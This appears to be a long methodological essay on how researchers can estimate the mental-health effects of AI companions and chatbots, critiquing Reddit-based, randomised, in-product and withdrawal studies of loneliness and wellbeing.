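People also leave dated records of themselves when they write online. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts to study users of Replika, a companion app. It compared what people wrote in the year before they first appeared in a Replika forum with what they wrote in the year after.

The researchers began with 47,923 posts by 10,643 people in the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025. They read through common phrases and found that "my Replika" and "my Rep" reliably identified people who used the app. Filtering by these phrases left 3,451 users. They treated the date of each user's first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums as the date of first use.

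There were three comparison groups:

- 13,383 people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini
- 13,016 people who posted in forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant
- 10,055 people from forums about films and cute animals who hadn't posted about AI assistants, each with a made-up start date drawn to resemble the real ones

Replika users differed from these people before they started using the app, so Yuan and colleagues matched the two groups on a propensity score. This is the estimated probability that someone belongs to the Replika group, given what they were like beforehand. People with the same score have, on average, the same measured characteristics, so a researcher can match on one number instead of hundreds. The researchers based the score on how often people posted, their use of the 500 most common words and of psychological categories of language,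 and how often their posts showed grief, loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts.

The team divided the scores into 100 bands and kept the 70 in which both groups had at least five people. That left 1,984 Replika users and excluded more than 40 percent of the original group, largely people with few counterparts in the other group. The largest remaining difference on any measured characteristic was 0.23 SD, down from 0.42. That is just under the team's limit of 0.25, though many researchers prefer a limit of 0.1.

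They then estimated a difference-in-differences:

effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (comparison users after − comparison users before)

If Replika users have always written more about loneliness, that difference is present both before and after, so it cancels out. Anything that changes both groups equally, such as a bad winter, also cancels out. The results below are percentage-point changes in the share of posts that a classifier tagged with each problem. All are statistically significant except the one marked with an asterisk.

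| Posts showing | Against chatbot users | Against voice-assistant users | Against people not posting about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28* | +0.54 |

An increase of 0.58 percentage points means about six more lonely posts in every thousand. Lonely posts were 63 to 106 percent more common than in the matched groups, which sounds like a much larger difference because few posts were lonely to begin with. Language about other people also increased relative to all three groups. Grief language rose relative to the two groups that used other technology, but not relative to the third. Posting rose relative to voice-assistant users and fell relative to the other two groups.

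The results on loneliness and suicidal thoughts are the strongest part of the study because they were in the same direction against three quite different comparison groups. That agreement doesn't rule out problems specific to the Replika users, however. One is that the study dates the start of use from a person's first post in a Replika forum. Someone may have used the app for months before posting, in which case part of its effect is already in the "before" year. Searching for the phrase "my Replika" also selects people who became attached to the app and misses many who tried it for a weekend, which is another case of survivor bias.

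By construction, everyone in the analysis began posting in Replika forums only after the "before" year. People there often discuss relationships and loneliness, so the tags could become more common even if users felt the same. Repeating the analysis without posts from those forums would show how much this affects the results. Separately, the tags may not capture how people feel at all.

### Did matching create part of the effect?

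Yuan and colleagues also list a mean difference for each group separately. For loneliness, it is 0.03 among Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 in the comparison groups. These appear to be changes from one year to the next. If so, the gap opened mainly because lonely posts became rarer in the comparison groups, while they became only slightly more common among Replika users.

Perhaps lonely writing fell across Reddit and Replika users missed out on the improvement, which would be a real harm. But matching can produce the same pattern when nothing has happened. Say that 2 percent of a typical Replika user's posts are lonely, year after year, compared with 1 percent in the comparison pool. To find a match, the researcher picks comparison users who also reached 2 percent. Some of them always post like that, but others just had a bad year. If 60 percent of the variation between people is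 stable, the matched group will on average drop back to

1 + 0.6 × (2 − 1) = 1.6 percent

the following year. The difference-in-differences is then (2 − 2) − (1.6 − 2) = +0.4 points, close to the smallest loneliness estimate in the study, although Replika did nothing in this example. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect on Yuan and colleagues' results should be weaker than in the example, because loneliness was only one of several hundred characteristics in their score.

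Leaving earlier symptoms out of the matching isn't obviously better. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (Ham and Miratrix, 2022) shows that matching on past outcomes also makes the groups more alike in ways nobody measured. The benefit is larger when past outcomes reliably reflect those unmeasured traits, and several earlier measurements are better than one. In the paper's example, test scores were already falling at schools that later lost their principal, and matching on past scores probably made the estimate more credible.

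Yuan and colleagues could check this directly with their data by matching people on only the first half of the "before" year and seeing whether the groups remain similar in the second half, when nobody had yet posted about Replika. If the comparison users' posts expressing loneliness drop in that half, Replika can't be the cause.

### Starting a companion during a break-up

Difference-in-differences relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without Replika, its users' average outcome would have changed by as much as the comparison group's did. The groups can start at different levels, but no other event may shift the outcomes of only one group around the time the users start using Replika.

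People often turn to companion chatbots at such moments. One person in the main Replika forum wrote about losing friends and asked whether the app could help. One of the 18 companion users whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost a partner and chose a chatbot character similar to them. The team acknowledges that events like these could have influenced its results.

Researchers at the University of Texas studied more than a million posts by 6,800 Reddit users who had been through a break-up. According to UT Austin News' *Use of Pronouns May Show Signs of an Impending Breakup* (2021), the users' language began to change three months before the break-up and returned to normal about six months after it. They wrote more personally and used "I" more often, which is sometimes a sign of sadness. The change appeared even in posts on other topics in other forums.

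Now consider a man whose posts are lonely 1 percent of the time in ordinary life and 4 percent of the time during those nine months. He starts using a companion that has no effect on him. His apparent result depends on when he starts:

| He first uses the companion | Lonely posts, year before | Lonely posts, year after | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the break-up | 1.75% | 2.50% | +0.75 points |
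| Six weeks later | 2.13% | 2.13% | 0 |
| Three months later | 2.50% | 1.75% | −0.75 points |

These figures stay the same if we compare him with someone whose year was uneventful. If a third of Replika users had started on the day of a break-up like his, that alone would add 0.25 points to the estimate, more than half the size of the smallest loneliness result. If most of them had waited three months after the break-up, the study would have understated any harm.

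Economists call the pattern in the last row of the table Ashenfelter's dip. People often join job-training programmes after their earnings have fallen, and *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) describes the simplest version, in which everyone whose earnings drop below some threshold signs up. A temporary drop would have reversed anyway, but the recovery looks like an effect of the programme. Biester, Pennebaker and Mihalcea (2022) found a similar pattern on Reddit in *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims*, which followed 5,854 people who revealed a depression diagnosis there. Their anxious and sad language increased before the announcement and fell afterwards, relative to matched users. If people first post about Replika at a similar low point, their distress should also fall afterwards, but in Yuan and colleagues' data it didn't. That is some evidence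 of a harmful effect, but the same result would be expected if people started using Replika while their troubles were still getting worse.

Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends by plotting smoothed averages for the year before, and saw no sign that the groups were drifting apart. Such a plot could reveal a long decline, but smoothing may hide one that lasts a few weeks, and no plot of the past can show a bereavement the day before someone downloads the app.

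Matching people on how they felt just before they started using a chatbot doesn't fully solve the problem either, as Zhang (2026) shows in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*. Suppose two people both score 40 for wellbeing this week. One usually scores 65, recognises a crisis and turns to a chatbot for help, while the other always scores about 40 and carries on as usual. The first will probably recover with or without the chatbot, but a study that matches them on this week's score will count her recovery as a benefit. Zhang therefore matches people on both their recent state and a long run of earlier outcomes, which shows what is normal for each of them. Applied to American family planning programmes, this method gave a larger estimated fall in births than ordinary difference-in-differences.

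The choice of comparison group matters for the same reason. According to *Difference-in-Differences for Heterogeneous Effects of General Treatment Strategies Accounting for Time-Varying Covariates* (2026), parallel trends hold only "by remarkable coincidence" when the comparison group is people who never start during the study and changing circumstances affect both who starts and how people fare. Some people never turn to a companion because their lives stayed calm. It is safer to compare someone who starts in March with everyone who had a similar history up to March and hadn't started yet, including those who will start in June.

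For break-ups, researchers could also find people who announced one on Reddit and compare those who took up a companion chatbot within a month with those who didn't. Both groups would be going through the same nine months. People with the worst break-ups might still be more likely to take up a companion, but that difference is much smaller than the one between people going through a break-up and people having an ordinary year.

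### Following people from their first day

Drug researchers had to deal with missing baselines long before chatbots existed. Several studies compared women who took hormone therapy after the menopause with women who didn't, and the results suggested that the therapy protected the heart. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, then found more heart disease among women who received oestrogen with progestin, especially early on. Survivor bias partly explains the difference, because many of the earlier studies had missed women who were harmed soon after starting treatment.

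A new-user design avoids this by including only people whom researchers can observe from their first dose. Everyone has a baseline from before that dose and stays in the study even if they stop taking the drug a week later. For chatbots, this design estimates the effect of starting to use one compared with not starting.

Target trial emulation adds a discipline to this. The researcher writes down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then copies it as closely as the records allow. For a companion app, the plan might read as follows:

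- Who can enter: adults who have never used a companion app
- What is compared: opening an account this month or not opening one
- When the clock starts: the day the account opens, or a matching day for the others
- What is measured: the WHO-5 score six months later
- How people are counted: by what they did in the first month, whatever they do afterwards

Someone who doesn't open an account in March can enter again in April, so the comparison group always consists of people who haven't started yet. The plan also makes some mistakes easier to notice. For instance, sorting people by whether they ever write "my Replika" uses information from after follow-up begins, which a real trial wouldn't have on the first day.

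An emulated trial doesn't randomly assign people to use a chatbot, so the researcher must still have measured whatever leads people to start using one. The participants also aren't always new users, as Perlis and colleagues' study shows.

### Beginning a cohort at sign-up

A developer could start a new-user cohort this week by inviting a random sample of new account holders to complete the WHO-5 and a short loneliness scale before their first message. The developer would also ask which other chatbots they had used and since when, and whether they had recently lost a job, a partner or someone close to them. It would need permission to contact them outside the app so that it could still reach those who delete the app.

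The company would still need a comparison group, and people fill in a sign-up questionnaire just when something has prompted them to act. Recruiting people before they start using an app would solve both problems. An outside team could enrol 10,000 people who don't use companion apps and send them a short questionnaire every month. If 2 percent of those who hadn't yet started did so each month, about 2,150 would have started within a year, many with several earlier scores that would show any dip before they started, and the rest would be the comparison group.

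The cohort would consist of late adopters. Someone who opens their first account in December 2026 has held off for four years. They may be older, poorer, more sceptical or less comfortable with computers than people who started using ChatGPT in its first winter. Researchers can give more weight to the late adopters who resemble early ones in age and education, but weighting can't correct for the difference in the product. The first users met a much weaker model, when hardly any of their friends or colleagues used one.

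New users of companion apps are easier to find, although many of them already talk to ChatGPT. For them, the study would estimate the effect of adding a companion app to existing chatbot use. Teenagers are the other large group of new users. A panel that starts surveying them at eleven or twelve could record several years of wellbeing before many of them open an account, provided that it also asks whether they use a chatbot for homework on a parent's phone.

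## Does randomisation make the baseline unnecessary?

If a researcher assigns chatbots by coin toss, nobody needs to know how the participants felt beforehand, because lonely, recently divorced and contented people are each as likely to land in one group as in the other. In the earlier example, chatbot users would have scored seven points below non-users even without the chatbot. Random assignment makes that selection difference zero on average, including the part that comes from things nobody measured.

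Randomisation balances the groups only on average, so they can still differ by chance. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, two random groups of 400 people each will typically differ by about 1.4 points before anyone uses a chatbot. Chance is equally likely to favour either group, so this difference isn't bias, but it is awkward when the chatbot's effect may be only a point or two.

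### What a baseline still adds

A study baseline lets the researcher remove much of this luck. The usual method, analysis of covariance, predicts each person's later score from their earlier one and compares how far the groups end up from the prediction. If r is the correlation between earlier and later scores, adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by

1 − r²

With a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the baseline multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. This improves precision about as much as doubling the number of participants, and reduces the typical error in the example from 1.4 points to 1.0.

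A correlation of 0.7 is on the high side. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 0.50 across 464 such correlations from 20 health trials, which reduces the required sample size by 25 percent. The correlations were lower when the two measurements were further apart in time.

Subtracting the earlier score from the later one is a cruder way to use a baseline. If one group happens to start two points ahead and the correlation is 0.7, it should end only 1.4 points ahead, so subtracting the full two points overcorrects. Walters and colleagues give the multiplier for this method as 2 − 2r. At a correlation of 0.5, subtraction is no better than ignoring the baseline, and below that it is worse.

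In the *Guidance Recap Podcast* from the FDA, the American drug regulator, agency statistician Dan Rubin recommends baseline adjustment as "low hanging fruit" but says the agency still accepts a simple unadjusted analysis.

Developers' old chat logs would be a poor substitute for a baseline questionnaire on wellbeing, because Anthropic found that time spent on Claude had almost no relationship with how people were doing. Adjusting for a predictor that correlates 0.1 with the outcome reduces the variance of the estimated effect by 1 percent.

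### Randomising people who have already started

The users in the earlier example score 55 and would have scored 53 if they had never used a chatbot. Suppose a developer gives a random half of them a new version. Four weeks later that half averages 56 and the other half still averages 55, so the new version raised scores by one point. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of starting to use a chatbot, because both averages include the two points gained by starting. The difference would still be one point if starting had lowered scores by eight. Neither a bigger trial nor a baseline taken at the start of the study would measure that effect, because the users were already using a chatbot by then.

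A new product doesn't have this problem. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial that compared students given Flourish, a wellbeing app, with a control group. By week six, the app group's positive mood was 0.33 SD higher. Loneliness fell in both groups as the semester went on, but faster among those with the app. Without the control group, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of Flourish. The trial measures the effect of starting to use the app, but Flourish nudges people to do things like thank a friend, which most chatbots don't do.

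### Text, voice and the minutes people chose

In the MIT and OpenAI trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of these differed significantly between the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whatever their group.

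In a March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. That analysis controlled for daily minutes of use, which can undo the randomisation because the assigned condition affected how long people used the chatbot. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and expressive-voice users averaged 6.16.

Suppose lonely people talk for six minutes by text and eight by voice, while everyone else talks for four by text and six by voice. Among people who talk for six minutes, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, so voice appears to reduce loneliness even though it had no effect. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for loneliness at the start, which removes much of this problem, but not the part caused by events during the four weeks.

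They first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after participants had spent a week with the assigned chatbot, so adjusting for those scores removes from the estimate some of whatever effect the chatbot had in that week. They measured loneliness before participants started, and that score predicted the final one with a coefficient of 0.88. If scores were about as spread out at the end as at the start, adjusting for the starting score would cut the unexplained variance in final scores by roughly three quarters.

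The link between heavy use and worse outcomes drew the most attention. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, rightly suspect reverse causation and propose analysing changes in scores instead of final scores, but this doesn't solve the problem. As long as the starting score stays in the equation, the two analyses give exactly the same estimate for minutes of use. If heavy users started out lonelier, leaving the starting score out can make heavy use look better than it is, because people who start with high scores usually have larger falls. Clifton and Clifton (2019) show this in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, and it is another case of regression to the mean.

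Ophir and colleagues imagine a heavy user, Jonny, whose loneliness falls from 32, the maximum, to 22. They worry that the analysis would count him as lonely rather than improved. But with a coefficient of 0.88 on starting loneliness and the sample's average loneliness, the predicted score for someone starting at 32 is about 30. Jonny ends eight points below that, so he counts as evidence in favour of heavy use. Their objection is stronger for people whose lives got worse during the trial and who talked to ChatGPT more as a result, because adjusting for a starting score can't correct for that.

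They also suggest that the main finding should be that participants became less lonely on average. This can't be attributed to ChatGPT either, because everyone in the trial used it, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as possible explanations.

### A friendlier model, in five strengths

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomised the chatbot's behaviour more finely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity that pushes its replies in a chosen direction. Theirs strengthened or weakened relationship-seeking behaviour in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, such as joking, claiming feelings or talking about itself. They could adjust this behaviour by degrees,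 and users couldn't easily override it through conversation.

The researchers set the model's warmth at five levels, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to them. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed their own lives or British politics, and whether the model had access to earlier conversations.

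| Outcome | Warmer models compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points out of 100 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

Sadness at parting grew by about two points a week, and faster with the warmer models. Most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may be partly a reaction to the end of the study. Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting. By the team's measurements, the typical model released in 2025 was between the neutral and moderately warm settings.

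In the first session, people found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the novelty wore off, and by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who chose between versions by asking users after one chat which they preferred would overrate the warmer one.

The interval for emotional health is narrow enough that the average effects of warm and cold models are unlikely to differ by more than a twentieth of a standard deviation. But comparing versions of a chatbot can't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

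The team also had a comparison group of 1,506 people who talked to the model once and answered the questionnaires again about a month later. Adjusted for starting scores, the emotional health of people who had spent the month discussing politics with the model was 0.09 SD better than this group's, and that of people who had discussed their own lives was no different. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the team didn't assign people to them at random. Someone who signs up for daily sessions may have more free time or a steadier life than someone who signs up for one. The baseline therefore has to remove bias as well as noise, and it can only remove bias from differences that show up in the starting scores.

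In the four-week trial, where conversation topics were assigned at random, personal conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did, by 0.06 SD. The comparison is fair, but we can't tell from it whether the personal conversations did harm or the political ones did good.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a randomised group without AI. Its longest study involved 1,364 American adults. Three of the groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One version agreed with whatever the user thought, another gave several perspectives without taking sides, and the third argued back. The fourth group only filled in surveys at the beginning and end.

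People who used the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent just as much time with other people, but became nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. How people felt didn't differ between the three versions, which fits the null results of Kirk and colleagues.

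The result for social satisfaction needs to be replicated, since the team had preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. A developer who made an ordinary chatbot somewhat less flattering should also probably expect a smaller change than this trial found. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery should matter most. The neutral version was also unusually neutral, because a second pass through the model removed any validation.

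Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction to a narrowing gap between how well people felt understood by the chatbot and by other people. But they randomised the chatbot's style, not how understood people felt, so this estimate depends on the same assumptions about confounders as one from a survey.

The group without AI is of limited use as a comparison. Its members did not take the weekly surveys, which measured social satisfaction, so the 0.20 SD can only be a difference between two styles of chatbot. They also had no instructions for the three weeks and could have kept asking their own chatbots for advice. Comparing them with the other participants would therefore estimate the effect of adding the study's conversations to whatever people already did. Researchers who want a group without any chatbot have to ask people to stop using them, as Zhao and colleagues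 did.

Dropout can also bias the results of any trial. About 16 percent of people in the AI groups didn't complete every session, while 10 percent of the group without AI missed a survey. If an extra 6 percent leave one group and they would have scored one standard deviation below average, the average of those remaining rises by 0.06 SD, as much as some of the effects in these trials. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but their test statistic fits a comparison of three groups, presumably the three with AI. Their result therefore supports the comparison between agreeable and neutral chatbots, but the comparison with no AI is less secure. A baseline helps with dropout too, because it shows whether the people who left were already doing worse.

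### Trials inside a live product

Four weeks of scheduled conversations with paid volunteers do not closely resemble how people normally use chatbots. Developers can run longer trials on real use, and they already have the systems to do it. According to *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (2024), online services routinely run thousands of A/B tests a year, randomly showing users different versions of a product. Most of these tests measure clicks, purchases or time spent. To measure wellbeing, the developer would keep each account on its assigned version for some weeks, then send the WHO-5 and a loneliness scale to a random sample from each group.

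To avoid survivor bias, the analysis should group people by the version the developer assigned them, even if they switched or quit, and the survey should reach them outside the app. If one version's users answer more often than the other's, the two groups of respondents may no longer be comparable. A short survey before the test would show how much those groups differed at the start.

Measuring slow effects requires a long-term holdout, in which the developer withholds a feature, such as memory of past conversations, from a random 1 percent of users for a year or more while everyone else gets it. If the developer draws this group from new accounts on the day they open, it can estimate the effect of having the feature from the first day, which a trial among established users can't do. Because both groups have the chatbot, the developer still can't estimate the effect of having a chatbot at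 all.

Holdout groups become less reliable over time, though, as people without the feature hear about it and go to a competitor that has it. If 30 percent of them do, and the competitor's feature has the same effect, the measured difference shrinks to 70 percent of the true one. An old model is also expensive to keep running, and it would be wrong to withhold a safety fix from anyone for the sake of a cleaner comparison.

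A staggered rollout is easier to defend because everyone gets the feature in the end. The developer divides users into, say, four random groups and switches the feature on for one group each month from January to April. In February, the developer can compare the January group with those still waiting. The order has to be random. If the rollout begins with paying customers or a single country, as it often does, the early and late groups differ in other ways. Once the last group gets the feature in April, nobody is left to compare with, so this schedule can measure effects over at most three months.

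### Inviting people at random

Often the feature is already available to everyone, and taking it away would annoy people. In that case, Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* recommends leaving the feature alone and randomising an encouragement to use it, such as a message or a more prominent button.

Social media companies have used this approach for things they couldn't assign directly. Twitter couldn't make people like a particular user's posts, so Mummalaneni (2026) used an experiment that randomly varied 4.9 million users' opportunities to receive likes and replies. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes a similar test in which Facebook collapsed the comment box under some people's posts for a random share of their friends. A chatbot developer can't make users confide in a chatbot either, but it can randomise whether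 the opening screen suggests doing so.

Say 40 percent of people use a companion feature without an invitation and 60 percent use it with one. A few months later, wellbeing is 0.02 SD lower on average among the people the developer invited. If nobody does the opposite of what the invitation suggests, there are three kinds of people:

| | Share | Uses it without an invitation | Uses it with an invitation |
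|---|---|---|---|
| Would use it anyway | 40% | yes | yes |
| Uses it only if invited | 20% | no | yes |
| Won't use it either way | 40% | no | no |

The invitation changed nothing for the first and last rows. The whole shift of −0.02 SD must therefore come from the 20 percent in the middle, whom statisticians call compliers, and the effect on them is

effect of the invitation on wellbeing / effect of the invitation on use = −0.02 / (0.60 − 0.40) = −0.10 SD

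The random invitation is called an instrumental variable, or instrument. The ratio avoids the selection bias that comes from comparing users with non-users, because it uses only the difference in use that the invitation created.

This estimate relies on the exclusion assumption, which is that the invitation affects wellbeing only by changing whether people use the feature. Even a small violation can matter a great deal, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies the error by five. If a warm message asking how someone is doing raises wellbeing by 0.01 SD on its own, then use must account for −0.03 SD, and the true effect on compliers is −0.15 SD. The division also multiplies the statistical uncertainty by five, so these experiments need very large samples.

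With chatbots, the assumption is most likely to fail among people who would have used the feature anyway. An invitation may take them from ten minutes a day to thirty. Any harm from the extra twenty minutes then appears in the top of the fraction, while the bottom includes only new users, so the developer wrongly attributes harm from heavier use to starting. The developer can check the logs for this by seeing whether time spent rose among more people than the invitation brought in. It also helps to keep the invitation plain and unemotional, and to send the other group an equally friendly message about something else.

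The assumption that the invitation puts nobody off can also fail, if some people find it creepy and stop using the feature. Even a perfect instrument estimates the effect only for compliers, the people who try a companion because they were invited. They are probably less lonely than people who went looking for one, so the −0.10 SD may not apply to the most devoted users. It does apply to the people whom a more prominent button would bring in, so it is the estimate a designer needs when deciding about the button.

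Stehlík (2026), in *Encouragement Design using instrumental variables*, calls the simple comparison between invited and uninvited people "less informative but basically bulletproof". The estimate from that comparison, −0.02 SD, is valid whether or not the exclusion assumption holds, because it measures the effect of sending the invitation, however that effect comes about. A developer should publish it alongside the instrumental-variables estimate.

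### Consent after Facebook

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week. Some saw fewer of their friends' cheerful posts and others saw fewer of the gloomy ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that when people saw fewer cheerful posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. The effect was tiny, but many users were angry to learn that a company had tried to change their mood without asking, and privacy campaigners complained to American regulators.

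The researchers had relied on users' agreement to Facebook's data policy. The journal's editor then published an expression of concern that the company might not have followed the usual principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. As a private company, Facebook had no legal duty to follow the federal rules for research on people. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the experiment had caused, and Facebook introduced a stricter internal review later that year.

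Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, has argued that such reactions are inconsistent. People object when a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions, but not when it gives everybody a single untested version, even though that exposes more people and nobody learns anything from it. Her argument is good when the company has no idea which version is better, but much weaker when it suspects that one of them makes people dependent. Showing that version to a million randomly chosen users without telling them would be hard to defend, even if the data were useful.

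The chatbot trials show that researchers can obtain consent and still run a valid experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues obtained consent from everyone but didn't tell them which style of chatbot they had. Kirk and colleagues explained the purpose of their study at the end and gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm. Participants used the button only for technical problems.

A developer could do the same with a standing panel of adult users who agree to receive different versions and occasional questionnaires, and who can leave at any time. It should ask for consent before assigning anyone to a version. If it asks afterwards, and people who enjoy the warmer version are keener to take part, the groups will differ again despite the randomisation. Even when it asks first, the results describe only people willing to join, who may be more trusting or less troubled than other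 users. The developer can partly check for such differences by comparing the panel's logs with everyone else's. It should also decide in advance how large a fall in wellbeing would end the test, and give someone outside the product team the power to stop it.

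## What can be learned by taking the chatbot away?

Even where nearly everyone already uses chatbots, researchers can randomise who gives them up. In a withdrawal experiment, they recruit current users, pay all of them to stop, and randomly assign some to stop for weeks and the others only briefly. Because assignment is random, the lack of measurements from before people used chatbots doesn't bias the comparison between stopping and continuing. It is harder to tell whether the result also shows what starting did to people.

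According to *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Zhao and colleagues chose this design because many earlier experiments had studied people taking up AI. AI assistants were already common when the team planned its study, and the team wanted to learn about sustained use.

### Two weeks without AI

Between May and July 2026, the team randomly assigned 306 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites in Chrome and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. It couldn't detect someone using Claude on a phone, so the team also asked people whether they had used an assistant during that time. Among people who completed the final survey, 92 percent of the one-day group and 81 percent of the fourteen-day group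 had abstained as asked.

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | −0.10 SD |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 SD |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD (not significant) |
| Emotional state and broader wellbeing | no significant difference |
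| Daily time spent working | −0.05 SD (not significant) |

About 84 percent of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3 percent of the topics in their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suspect that asking a chatbot for a recipe or an idea replaces a short conversation with a relative or colleague. In written answers at the end, about 8 percent of the two-week group said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked AI. Another 42 percent of answers described little or no change in social life.

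The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. If the standard deviation on the UCLA scale is about ten points, 0.10 SD is one point, equivalent to changing one of the twenty answers by one step. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD. The team had named loneliness and emotional state in advance as separate hypotheses and did not correct for testing both. A simple correction would double the p-value to 0.056, just over the usual threshold of 0.05.

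Zhao and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 SD, but they had planned the trial to detect one of 0.30 SD. Repeated surveys made the trial more sensitive. Judging by the p-value, it had about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 SD, and a lower chance of detecting one of 0.10 SD. When a trial is barely sensitive enough, estimates that reach significance tend to be inflated by chance, so the true effect may well be smaller than 0.10 SD.

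The main analysis also differs from the one the team preregistered, which compared only the first and last surveys. The published model uses all five surveys up to the end of the break. The team reports that a version of the planned analysis gave estimates of similar size and direction.

### What participants expected

People in a withdrawal experiment know whether they are giving up the chatbot, and may guess what the researchers hope to find. If they adjust their answers to match, the resulting bias is called a demand effect. The control group's one-day break is meant to reduce this problem, because everyone is then in a study about giving up AI and has agreed to do so for money.

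This helps less as the study goes on. By day fourteen, the control group has been using ChatGPT again for nearly two weeks, while the other group still can't open it. On most days, the researchers also asked both groups how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. Those questions may have hinted at the hypothesis or prompted participants to ring a friend, but only the two-week group had much reason to connect their social lives with the absence of AI.

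Participants didn't report better moods too, as they probably would have if they wanted to please the researchers. That is some evidence against a general demand effect, but people may specifically expect that less AI means more human contact. A future trial could test this by telling a random half of participants that the researchers expect a break to help, and telling the other half that the researchers expect it to hurt. If both halves gave similar answers, expectations could not explain much. Phone records of calls and messages would also be harder for participants to distort than questionnaire answers.

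The two-week group could also earn more for staying off AI, $80 compared with the control group's $5.71 for a single day, though the daily rate was the same. Eighty dollars may cheer someone up or pay for dinner with friends. Offering the control group $80 as well would have removed this difference, at a cost of about $24,000.

Everyone in the trial had agreed to stop for $40 a week. People who need ChatGPT for their job, or depend on it to get through the evening, might have asked for far more, so the trial probably left out many of those with the most to lose. The result applies only to people the offer can persuade, as with an invitation to use a feature. Researchers could randomly offer different amounts and check whether stopping has a different effect on people who accept only the larger ones.

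### Who finished the study

The one-day break was also supposed to keep dropout similar in the two groups, but 14 percent of the two-week group missed the final survey, compared with 26 percent of the control group. Perhaps the prospect of $80 kept people interested. Uneven dropout could make giving up AI look beneficial if, for example, the control participants who left were those whose social lives had improved during the study. The remaining control participants would then be lonelier on average than the two-week group, even if giving up AI had no effect.

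Zhao and colleagues dealt with dropout partly by inverse-probability weighting, which makes the people who finished stand in for similar people who left. A person who finished counts as two people if their earlier answers suggested a 50 percent chance of finishing, and as 1.25 if they suggested an 80 percent chance. The reweighted estimates were close to the main ones, which suggests that dropout linked to the differences the team measured didn't distort the results much. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded reasons for leaving, such as a new friendship or a bad week.

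Lee bounds require only the weaker assumption that anyone who would finish in the control group would also finish in the two-week group. Under that assumption, about 13.6 percent of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey would have dropped out if they had been in the control group. Nobody knows which people these are, so the analyst removes the loneliest 13.6 percent and recalculates the effect, then repeats the calculation with the least lonely 13.6 percent removed instead.

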